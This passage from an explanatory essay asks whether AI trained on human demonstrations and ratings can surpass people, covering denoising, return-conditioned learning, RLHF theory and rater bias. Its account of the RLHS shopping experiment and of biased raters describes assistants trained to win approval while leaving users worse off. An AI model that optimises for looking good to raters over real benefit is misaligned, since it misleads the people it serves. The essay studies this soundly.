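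Another possible explanation is that a small model that never sees the board can't play much better than 1500, whatever its data. The two successful models ended up at about the same level despite learning from players of different strength. The experiment doesn't rule this explanation out, so it is better evidence that denoising works than of how much it can improve play.

Evidence from ordinary language is thinner. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

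### Choosing among sources and combining them

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes three ways a model can surpass the people in its data. Skill denoising means removing their errors. Skill selection means answering each question as the people who know the subject would. Skill generalisation means combining facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could. The paper tests all three by training language models on text that simulated experts write about a fictional world.

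In the denoising test, lowering the temperature to zero made a large difference. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the correct answer is still the most common.

For skill selection, the paper divides the facts into 5,000 clusters and gives experts different levels of knowledge in each. An expert writes down a fact from a given cluster with probability

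α · s + (1 − α)

where s is the share of that cluster the expert knows correctly, and α measures how far experts keep to subjects they know. At α = 0 they write about everything equally. If α is 0.9, an expert who knows 90% of one cluster and 1% of another is about eight times as likely to write down a fact from the first. The paper tested values of α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who each knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. Given enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as experts kept more closely to their subjects.

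Selection can overcome a shared misconception that would win a plain vote. If each of the three specialists who scored 33% now writes 60% of the text about their own field, and the other two write 20% each, the right answer gets 60% of the probability and the misconception gets 40%. The copier then scores 60% at temperature 1 and 100% near temperature zero, even though on each question two of the three people still believe the wrong answer. The experiment is a weak test of this because its simulated experts appear to have made random errors rather than shared ones.

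In the test of skill generalisation, each expert knew one cluster of facts. One expert might know that an engineer works for a certain firm, and another that the firm is based in a certain town, but no expert could say which town the engineer's employer is based in. The model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. It was also trained on up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer.

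The model then answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Wording the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When it first wrote out the intermediate step, here the name of the firm, it got more than 60% right. Writing out the step splits the question into two, and some expert could answer each. The model had nearly all the facts it needed, so its remaining failures came from not combining them.

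Cunningham calls this mechanism interpolation and illustrates it with a linear model. In an example with the same structure, a typical house suffers £80,000 of damage in a flood. One surveyor has seen that a flood barrier reduces this to £40,000, and another has seen that a pump reduces it to £60,000. Neither knows about the other's cases. A system that learns from both surveyors and adds the two savings predicts £20,000 of damage for a house with a barrier and a pump. If the savings do add up, its prediction is correct, and neither surveyor could have made it from their own cases.

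Cunningham offers GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a possible real case. It could answer questions in Catalan, although only about 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It could presumably tell Catalan readers things that nobody had written in Catalan and perhaps that no Catalan speaker knew, but someone who spoke another language did know them. Writing in 2023 and 2024, Cunningham had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could.

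### Different assumptions and unspoken skill

Cunningham adds two mechanisms. One is that a computer may start from better assumptions, or priors, than people do, and so find patterns in people's records that they missed. He imagines a language model trained on centuries of observations by astronomers who had not noticed a cycle in them. If a user asked where Venus would be on 16 June, the model might give the wrong answer those astronomers would have given. If the user instead gave it the start of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue with the correct position.

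This partly answers Silver and Sutton's argument that a system trained on ancient reasoning would be stuck with ancient ideas. Someone who believed that spirits moved the planets could still record their positions correctly. Even if everyone shares a false theory, accurate observations in the training data can contradict it. The mechanism can't help where people recorded only their conclusions, or never made the observations that would have exposed the mistake. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

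The other mechanism draws on tacit knowledge, skill that people use but can't put into words. In an example from Bratko, eight students learned to balance a simulated pole by watching four moving bars on a screen, without knowing what the bars stood for. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. After about a week, none of their programs could complete the task. One of the two students later gave recordings of his own control to a learning program, which produced several controllers that worked.

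In that case a machine learned a skill that its owner couldn't explain, but that doesn't by itself make the machine better at it. To explain how a machine could become better, Cunningham points out that people can often tell that a text is persuasive without being able to write one equally persuasive. If a model learns to predict those reactions, a computer can search through far more texts than any person could and find one that the model scores higher than anything people have written. This method relies on people's judgements as well as their texts, so the argument applies more to learning from ratings than to copying demonstrations.

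### Which human bars each mechanism can pass

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "better than people": better than the average person (weak), better than people's pooled answer (medium), better than the best single person (strong) and better than the best person on each question (super-strong). The table shows the highest of these standards that each of these mechanisms can meet in favourable conditions.

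| Mechanism | Highest bar it can pass | Effect of errors that people share |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Strong | The common error wins the vote |
| Skill selection | Strong, and it can equal the super-strong bar | Little, if informed people write most of the text on the subject |
| Skill generalisation, or interpolation | Super-strong | One wrong fact can spoil the combined answer |
| Better priors | Super-strong | Little, if people recorded their observations accurately |
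| Tacit knowledge with search | Super-strong | Search may favour texts that exploit the error |

Denoising can beat every individual because it gives the crowd's answer. When people choose among fixed answers, the pooled human answer is the majority vote, so denoising can equal the medium bar but not beat it. Skill selection can beat a majority vote, as the three specialists show, because it gives more weight to whoever writes most on a subject.

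Neither of the two can pass the super-strong bar on such questions. The most probable answer is always one that some demonstrator gives, so the copier can at best match a user who knows which demonstrator to ask each time. Numerical estimates are an exception if a system averages them, because the average can be a number that nobody gave. To do better than the best person on every question, a system generally has to produce an answer that isn't in its data, as skill generalisation does.

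Even a system that only reached the strong bar would help the councillor a great deal, since the councillor could rarely get the best expert's time. A system that matched the right expert on every subject would be more helpful than any one adviser, even if it knew only what people already know.

Whether real training data meet the conditions for this depends on who writes about what. Cunningham argues that language models work well because people mostly write about what they know, and that copying should give poor results where the least informed people write the most. He suggests conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. When he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, about the traits of Virgos, it listed them as facts.

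Later training can weaken the link between what people write about and what they know. People who write web pages choose their own topics, but contractors who write demonstrations answer the requests they receive. Cunningham warns that training on the contractors' answers may make a model less able to draw on an expert's niche knowledge, even though it improves performance on most tests. If a contractor's guess about floods contradicts a hydrologist's articles, imitating the contractor more closely makes the model's answer worse.

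Developers could instead try to work out which contributors to trust. *REALM* (2026) proposes a way to do this for language models trained on example answers written by people, called annotators. The method requires a record of who wrote each answer, but no information about the answers' quality. It treats each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a uniform random guess, weighted by the annotator's expertise, which it learns during training. According to *REALM*, earlier uses of this approach in tasks that involve a series of decisions recovered the demonstrators' skill levels and improved imitation.

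The method makes the same assumption about errors as Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3. If annotators err at random, those who agree with one another are probably right, and the method can learn to rely on them. But if most annotators share a misconception, they also agree with one another, so the method would tend to treat them as the experts and the one person who knows better as unreliable.

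## The case that predicting people takes more than human ability

A model that predicts text may need abilities that the people who wrote the text never used. Yudkowsky (2023), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument about GPTs, OpenAI's series of language models, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing couldn't become more intelligent than the writers.

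### Why prediction can be harder than writing

His simplest example is a web page that lists numbers beside their two prime factors. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97, multiplied them to get 8,633, and wrote the product first. A model that processes the page from left to right has to predict 89 from 8,633. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product gets much harder as the primes get larger.

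The loss function rewards a model for learning to factor. If each number is one token and the list puts the smaller prime first, a model that can't factor and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes adds 3.04 to its loss, while a model that can factor adds nothing. Yudkowsky's point was that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond anything the writer could do, though he did not expect GPTs to factor the products of large primes.

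Other kinds of text are also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the results without running it. A writer may spend days on an essay, while the model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky argues that someone who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make could play you convincingly on stage without being as error-prone as you are.

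This is consistent with the proof that a perfect copier is no better than its best demonstrator. In the proof, a demonstrator's ability is measured by the answers in the data. In the list of primes, a correct factor follows every product, so the writer counts as perfect at factoring. But the same writer might be unable to factor a product that someone else chose. A copier that only matches the text can therefore do better than its author could on request.

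### Two replies

In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accepted that predicting internet text is not capped at human level. He objected to the further conclusions that a GPT's task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

Kulveit pointed out that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel. Predicting sense data perfectly would also take unlimited ability, since the data might come from a particle collider. People don't have unlimited ability, so the difficulty of predicting perfectly tells us little about what a brain or a network will learn. Both have to use limited resources where they reduce error most. Kulveit thought the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic mistake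 is often to reproduce the reasoning that led to it. A network that does so may think rather like a person. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, according to a later review, Yudkowsky retreated to the narrower claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed that a GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he asked whether a model's most useful thinking is what it does to predict people or what it produces by predicting them. Suppose a user wants to know how a news story will end. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method works better, the model is relying on steps copied from people. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful one for most economically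 important tasks, and he expected AI to transform the world well before the limit in which copying no longer helps.

### What a network learns and what it outputs

Yudkowsky's argument is about the ability needed to predict people. It does not establish whether a network trained on that task learns more than any person knows, or whether a user who asks for help benefits from what the network learns.

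Christiano used a variant of rock paper scissors to show that a system can learn little from a very hard task. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game extremely hard, yet a system that wins a third of its games has learned nothing useful. Similarly, a model can predict most web pages well without learning to factor large numbers.

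Networks learn some things that their training text never states. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. A simple formula applied to the network's internal activity could estimate White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. The trained network's activity was also a much better basis for distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The model had apparently learned to judge skill because doing so helped it predict moves. A human coach can also judge skill, so this result is not evidence of superhuman learning.

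A large model has probably learned about more subjects than any one person, since nobody can read as much as its training data contains. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, claimed without giving measurements that GPT-2, a model from 2019, already predicted most text better than people do. If he was right, most of that advantage was of little use, because being better at guessing that "rainy" will follow "It was a" doesn't improve a flood summary.

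Users may not get the useful knowledge a model has. In Cunningham's Venus example, the model repeats the astronomers' mistake when asked a question but may correctly complete a partly written observation. Both answers are good predictions, because a question resembles pages on which people stated their beliefs, and the start of an observation resembles an observer's log. But people who want help usually ask questions, and few councillors would think to give the model the first half of next year's flood record to complete.

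Cunningham's mathematical model suggests that a copier can predict less accurately when people record what they believe instead of what they saw. In the earlier example, one surveyor had seen a barrier save £40,000 of the usual £80,000 of flood damage, and another had seen a pump save £20,000. Each surveyor might instead publish estimates for every kind of house, assuming that anything they haven't seen makes no difference. Cunningham conjectures that a copier would then learn the average of their beliefs, which is that a barrier saves £20,000 and a pump £10,000. It would predict £50,000 of damage for a house with both, instead of £20,000, and £60,000 for a house with only a barrier, although the first surveyor had seen that the damage was £40,000.

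*Inside-Out* (2025) measured a gap of this kind in three language models. It compared how well scores computed from a model's internal activity and scores computed from its outward behaviour ranked possible answers to factual questions. The internal scores consistently ranked the answers more accurately, with an average relative gap of 40%. This shows that a model's outputs can understate what it has learned, but the experiment didn't compare the models with people, so the hidden knowledge may all have been ordinary.

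### Asking for a person who doesn't exist

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that users could get more out of a model by asking it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but Sutskever thought a good enough model could extrapolate. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people, because to predict them well a model has to learn how their thoughts and characteristics produce their behaviour. It could then work out what someone with a new set of characteristics would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

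Researchers have tested a similar idea in games and simulated robots, under the name return-conditioned supervised learning. The training data are recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its total reward, or return. The copier learns to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. A user then asks for a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the copier acts as follows:

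π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)

Here β(a|s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in situation s, and g is the requested return. P(g|s, a) is the share of attempts that reached g after action a in s, and P(g|s) is the share that reached g across all actions in s.

Suppose 10% of contractors check a flood report's figures against its appendix before summarizing it, and 60% of their summaries are excellent. Of the summaries by contractors who don't check, 10% are excellent, so 15% of all summaries are excellent. A model that copies the contractors, when asked for an excellent summary, checks the figures with probability 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.15, or 40%. If checking causes the difference in quality, 30% of the model's summaries will be excellent, twice the contractors' rate.

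The gain can be much larger. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested methods on a game in which the player must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The training data came from players that moved at random. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| | 1,000 random attempts | 10,000 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Copying all the attempts | 1.4% | 1.6% |
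| Copying only the successful attempts | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Copying all, then asking for success | 71.8% | 94.6% |

The copier far surpassed the average player in its data, but so did one that copied only the successes. Sutskever's proposal requires more than surpassing the average, because nobody in the data has the insight the user is asking for. If a return never occurred in the data, P(g|s, a) and P(g|s) are both zero, so the formula's result is undefined. The copier's behaviour then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

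Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests on two kinds of network in a simulated walking task. Performance generally rose with the requested return until the request was near the best return in the data. With higher requests, a simple network performed much worse if most of its data came from poor attempts, while the performance of a transformer, the design that language models use, held steady. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring impossible requests. When they changed its design to prevent this, its performance fell too.

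There is at least one exception. *Decision Transformer* reports that in Seaquest, an Atari game, its copier could achieve higher returns than any in its data. But in the paper's main test, the copier averaged only 2.5 in that game, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. Exceeding play this weak is less impressive than outperforming the best people.

Chess models that take requests also tend to stay within the range of their training data. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a model that imitates players of a requested rating. When the requested rating was far below those in its training data, the model partly went back to stronger play. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model to follow written descriptions of playing style. Asking an early version to castle on the queen's side raised that side's share of castling from 10% to 39%. But eight different requests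 for strong play produced ratings between 1765 and 1836, compared with 1828 for no request, and requests for weak play made no difference either. Badanin explains that every game in this stage of training came from strong players, so the model never saw a description paired with weak play and couldn't learn how to follow a request for it.

Internet text is more varied than the data in the game experiments. It contains good and bad work on most subjects, often with clues to which is which. Asking a language model for an expert's answer may well therefore produce better work than asking for any answer. A request could also lead the model to combine one person's patience with another's knowledge of hydrology, even if nobody in the data has both. That is closer to pooling people's skills than to reaching a new level of insight. The game experiments used small networks trained on narrow tasks,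 so they don't show how far a large language model could extrapolate. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model will produce superhuman work just because someone asks for it.

Asking for success can also lead the copier to choose actions that succeeded only by luck. Suppose that one choice always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. If a user asks for a return of 1, the copier always picks the second choice, because only that choice ever gave 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works well when chance plays almost no part and the requested return is common enough in the data. They also show that it can't in general combine the good halves of two different attempts.

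Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, proposed a version for chess. If a model learned from game records that give the winner before the moves, a user could write that White wins and have the model supply White's moves. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. The formula suggests a smaller gain if all the games were played by humans. If White wins 55% of games after one move and 50% after another, naming White as the winner raises the odds of the better move over the other by only 10%. White also won some of those games because Black blundered, which the model can't make its opponent do.

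### Drawing knowledge out by further training

Developers can also change the model instead of the request, by training it further. A speculative forum post, *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?*, argues that the result would depend on what the network had already learned. It might contain something like a separate model of each type of person and select the one that fits the prompt. Further training could then do little more than produce a slightly different person. Or it might contain one general store of knowledge and an estimate of how much of it the current writer has. Further training could then raise that estimate to cover the whole store, and the model could use all of that knowledge at once. The post is based on less than an hour of thought and presents each of its hypotheses as likely to be wrong in detail.

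A common method is to have the model produce many answers, keep the successful ones and train it to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that, if done exactly, this never makes the model worse. He also shows how much it helps. For a single choice, let Q(a) be the chance of success after action a. One round raises the success rate by the proportion

Var[Q(a)] / (E[Q(a)])²

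where the variance and the mean are over the model's own choices. For the contractors' summaries, both the variance and the squared mean are 0.0225, so the proportion is 1 and the success rate doubles, as before. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time, and success depends only on the answer, one round can take it to 100%.

But the gain is tiny when the options have similar success rates. In Russo's example, a system chooses equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. A model that never gives the right answer has no successes to imitate.

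This makes further training more dependable than prompting for drawing out knowledge that a model sometimes expresses. Training could make the model usually give an answer that it now gives rarely because few people in its data would have given it. However, someone or something has to identify the successes. Russo's examples of success for language models are a correct answer and a positive human rating. If raters can't recognise one of the model's occasional good answers, they may mark it as a failure, and the training will then make it rarer.

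## The case that ratings cannot teach what raters fail to recognise

Silver and Sutton object to ratings as well as to imitation. Raters usually judge a system's proposals before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Suppose an assistant proposes an unfamiliar flood defence that would work, but the engineers rating its answers think it looks wrong. They give the proposal a low score, and training makes the assistant less likely to suggest something similar again.

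### Judging before and after the result

Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake. An expert can read the recipe and predict how good the cake will be, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. Both judgements come from people, but only the eater's is based on the result. If the reward depends on the eater's report, a recipe that looks odd to every expert can still earn a high reward. Silver and Sutton object more to judging before the result is known than to using people as judges. They call signals based on results grounded rewards, and their other examples include exam results for a language tutor and resting heart rate for a health assistant.

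Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much the timing of ratings matters. They trained two versions of a small language model as shopping assistants, one on ratings of the conversation alone and the other on ratings that also took account of a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model gave the ratings during training. Then 200 people used the assistants to shop for products with a required feature, such as an 8K screen. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

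| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would on average have done better to buy nothing, yet its first ratings were as high as the other assistant's. The experiment used an artificial shop and small models, but it shows that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in helpfulness.

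Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in August 2024. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what looks good to people, not whether an answer solves the problem. The Decoder reports that he imagined training AlphaGo this way. People would pick which of two Go positions they preferred, and AlphaGo would learn to score well on a reward model fitted to about 100,000 of these comparisons. The real AlphaGo surpassed human players by learning from whether it won.

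Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on actual rewards in an open domain at scale. This is now partly out of date, because many developers train models on results that a program can check. But the tasks he listed as lacking an obvious objective reward, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, are still difficult.

### When two answers look the same

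The formulas for the reward model and for the ideal result of RLHF make the argument exact. Suppose that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. A reward model that fits their choices gives A a lead of log(p/(1 − p)). With this lead, the ideal RLHF model has the following odds of giving A instead of B:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the model before RLHF, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from it. If raters can't tell the answers apart, p is one half and the last factor is 1, so the odds don't change. RLHF therefore can't correct a figure in the flood summary if raters never check it.

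An even split of votes can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that raters have missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, a rater prefers A with probability

σ(η + a · Δ)

where σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities, and Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after full consideration. The number a measures how much attention the rater pays to that difference, and η is the pull of other things, such as the format or order of the answers. Votes depend on a and Δ only through their product, so a large difference that raters barely notice produces the same votes as a small one that they see clearly.

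Lower attention increases the number of ratings needed. By Xing's bound, if η is zero and the true difference is 1, finding the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/a² ratings. That means at least 4 ratings when a is 1, 324 when it is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01.

Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even if most raters are right about every pair. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the best of three summaries to the second best, 60% prefer the best to the worst, and 88% prefer the second best to the worst. In Xing's calculation, a reward model fitted equally to all three comparisons ranks the second-best summary first, because raters preferred it to the worst by such a wide margin. Such inconsistency seems to be small in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and found that no single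 set of scores could fit them all, but the best set came very close.

Xing suggests that developers also record how long raters take. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they answered faster when the difference was larger, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that individual choices did not. But the participants could see the bars, whereas a rater who doesn't notice a wrong figure has no reason to answer faster or slower because of it.

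### Random and shared errors

Suppose several raters choose between a summary with the right figure and one with the wrong figure, and the developer accepts the majority's choice or tosses a coin if the vote is tied. The table shows how often the developer gets the right summary if the raters vote independently.

| How often each rater picks the right summary | 5 raters | 500 raters |
|---|---|---|
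| 60% | 68% | More than 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | Less than 0.01% |

Adding raters cancels out their independent mistakes, but it also lets a tendency they share decide the result. Raters may, for example, be right only 40% of the time because the wrong summary sounds more confident, and adding more of them then makes the majority more likely to choose it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this distinction to reward models. It argues that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels, but that a reward model is likely to learn an error that pushes many raters in the same direction. It gives the example of a seemingly negligible bias that raises the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. With a β of 0.1, the formula for RLHF multiplies that answer's odds by about 3.3.

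Some of these shared tendencies are well known. Raters often favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and Lambert notes that an answer's opening words can influence their choices too much. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for rating errors of this kind in a public set of human ratings from the AI company Anthropic. It picked out the 100 choices that a preference for length seemed to have affected most. In these, the answer the original raters chose often contained factual errors, while the one they rejected was relatively accurate. Because the method searched for suspicious cases, the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

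### What rankings leave out

Raters who always recognise the better answer may still not give a system enough information, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that this loss of information can be serious even with unlimited, error-free rankings.

In their simplest example, an assistant receives three requests and has three strategies. It can't tell the requests apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. With concrete strategies and values filled in, the example looks like this:

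| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Use a specialised method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Work carefully and check | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

On each request, the best strategy gets two ranking points, the next best gets one and the worst gets none. This voting rule is called the Borda count, and earlier research had shown that RLHF in effect chooses its winner. RLHF would therefore teach the assistant to answer directly, although careful work is worth 35% more in total. Careful work loses because it is not the best strategy for any request.

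A better algorithm can't solve the problem. If careful work were worth 0.1 on every request instead of 0.9, the rankings would be the same, but answering directly would be the best choice. An algorithm that receives only rankings can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that a model has m strategies after the prediction stage, that later training affects only which strategy it uses when, and that requests are too varied for it to recognise the best strategy for each. For any such model and any way of learning from rankings, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. The proof constructs a goal on which the given algorithm does badly, so this is a worst case and doesn't show how much developers usually lose.

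Reasoning strategies are especially vulnerable because many of them resemble the careful strategy in the example. Backtracking, in which a model goes back over its steps, can correct mistakes on hard problems but only makes the answer longer on easy ones. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answers without backtracking in a large majority of cases. A human rater might have chosen differently. The test also left out cases where backtracking corrects an otherwise wrong answer, and a rater who could recognise the correct answer would reward backtracking there.

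Raters' mistakes can sometimes reveal how much better one answer is than another. If raters are less consistent when two answers are close in quality, the share who prefer one answer indicates the size of the difference. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as almost everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The votes are therefore nearly the same, even though the medical choice matters far more. They also prove that no algorithm that learns only which answers are better than others can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

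Comparisons can also fall short because users want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied users whose choices are noisy but become more consistent as the difference in value grows. This kind of noise limits the worst-case loss in average value, but some loss remains however many users take part. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and a user chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value.

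Gölz and colleagues found that when RLHF limits how far the model may drift, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially as users' choices become more consistent. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later analysed RLHF with a cap on the rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and judged it more favourably, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Asking raters for more than a ranking would help. According to Zhao and colleagues, a number of scored judgements proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. Raters reported that this took only 6–10% longer than plain comparisons, and models trained on the results did better on tests of human preference. Both methods still rely on people's ratings, so neither can help with a medical error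 that no rater notices.

### The argument for an error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that a system trained only on human signals has a minimum error that no amount of data or computing power can remove. Let Y be the correct answer, S the signal that people give and Θ the trained model. If everything the model learns about Y comes through S, then

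I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; S)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a standard result in information theory. It means that a learner can't extract information from the ratings that they don't contain.

Suppose either of two figures could be correct, and raters would respond the same way whichever it was. If one is correct 70% of the time, a learner that depends on the ratings will be wrong at least 30% of the time. This is the most useful part of the argument because it derives the minimum error rate from a specific distinction that raters miss.

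The paper's main theorem adds less, because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. It assumes that the model that best fits people's signals is worse at the real task than the best possible model, by at least some amount γ, and concludes that a learner that fits those signals perfectly will fall short by at least γ. The theorem doesn't show that such a gap exists for any real group of raters.

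Another of his theorems is wrong as stated. It holds that if people's bias differs between possible models, the model they like best must be worse than the truly best one. But if raters exaggerate every model's true value by 10%, their bias varies from model to model and they still like the best one most. Rodriguez Dominguez also counts random noise as a source of the floor, although enough ratings can average out independent errors.

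His experiments don't establish a floor either. In one, three reward models trained on a public set of human preferences matched the human choice on only 40–44% of new pairs, which is worse than chance. When he increased the training data from 2,000 pairs to 16,000, their accuracy rose from 35–37% to 44–46%, so it had not clearly reached a limit. He also treated the human choices as correct, so the test couldn't have measured a gap between those choices and the truth.

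In another experiment, a reward model given a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems picked the correct one about 70% of the time. Adding a signal that showed which solution matched the answer key necessarily raised this to 100%. The 70% figure illustrates how far a reward model can be from a test of correctness, but it comes from one small experiment and is weak evidence of what better raters or more data could achieve.

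### What else a learner can draw on

The main reply to these arguments is that assistants don't depend on ratings alone. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts this. His floor applies only when all the information about the correct answer comes through people, and it disappears if the learner gets enough information elsewhere, such as by running a program or looking something up.

He counts human-written text as part of what comes through people, but it is a separate source from ratings, and a model trained to imitate a hydrologist's writing can contain information that its lay raters lack. In the formula for RLHF, this information affects π₀, the model before RLHF. If that model answers some question correctly 90% of the time and raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, RLHF can leave its accuracy at 90%.

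Background knowledge can also improve the reward. Developers usually build reward models from language models, so when raters catch figures that don't match their source, a reward model might learn that figures should match and apply this to figures nobody checked. However, if it also learns from many ratings in which people missed such mistakes, it may learn to ignore them. Liang and colleagues instead have a language model simulate what would happen if the user followed the advice, and show the rater the simulated outcome. They argue that this helps even if the simulation comes from the assistant's own knowledge and contains errors, provided the advice can't influence the simulation.

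Knowledge from earlier training gives less protection when raters share a misconception. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 90% of the time before RLHF and a popular wrong answer the other 10%, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. RLHF lowers the model's accuracy to 86% with a β of 1 and to 14% with a β of 0.1, even though the model may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. Testing the answers themselves can prevent this, because training can then reward correct answers instead of the ones raters prefer.

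## The case that judging is easier than doing

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. A councillor may be unable to summarise 200 pages on flood defences well in one page, but can still say which of two summaries is clearer. If the contractors who rate a system's summaries can do the same, their ratings can train it to write better summaries than they could write themselves.

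Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge and compares it to the old finding that people are much better at recognising a word they have seen before than at recalling it. He sees the same asymmetry in image generators. Developers first train a network to recognise which images fit a caption, then use it to make a new image for a new caption. Computers roughly match the average person at recognising images but far outperform people at making them.

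The argument holds only if the system sometimes produces better work than its demonstrators did and raters tend to prefer that work.

### Three early experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The system tried out movements, and a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. In this early form of RLHF, rating and training ran side by side, so the robot's new attempts supplied more clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

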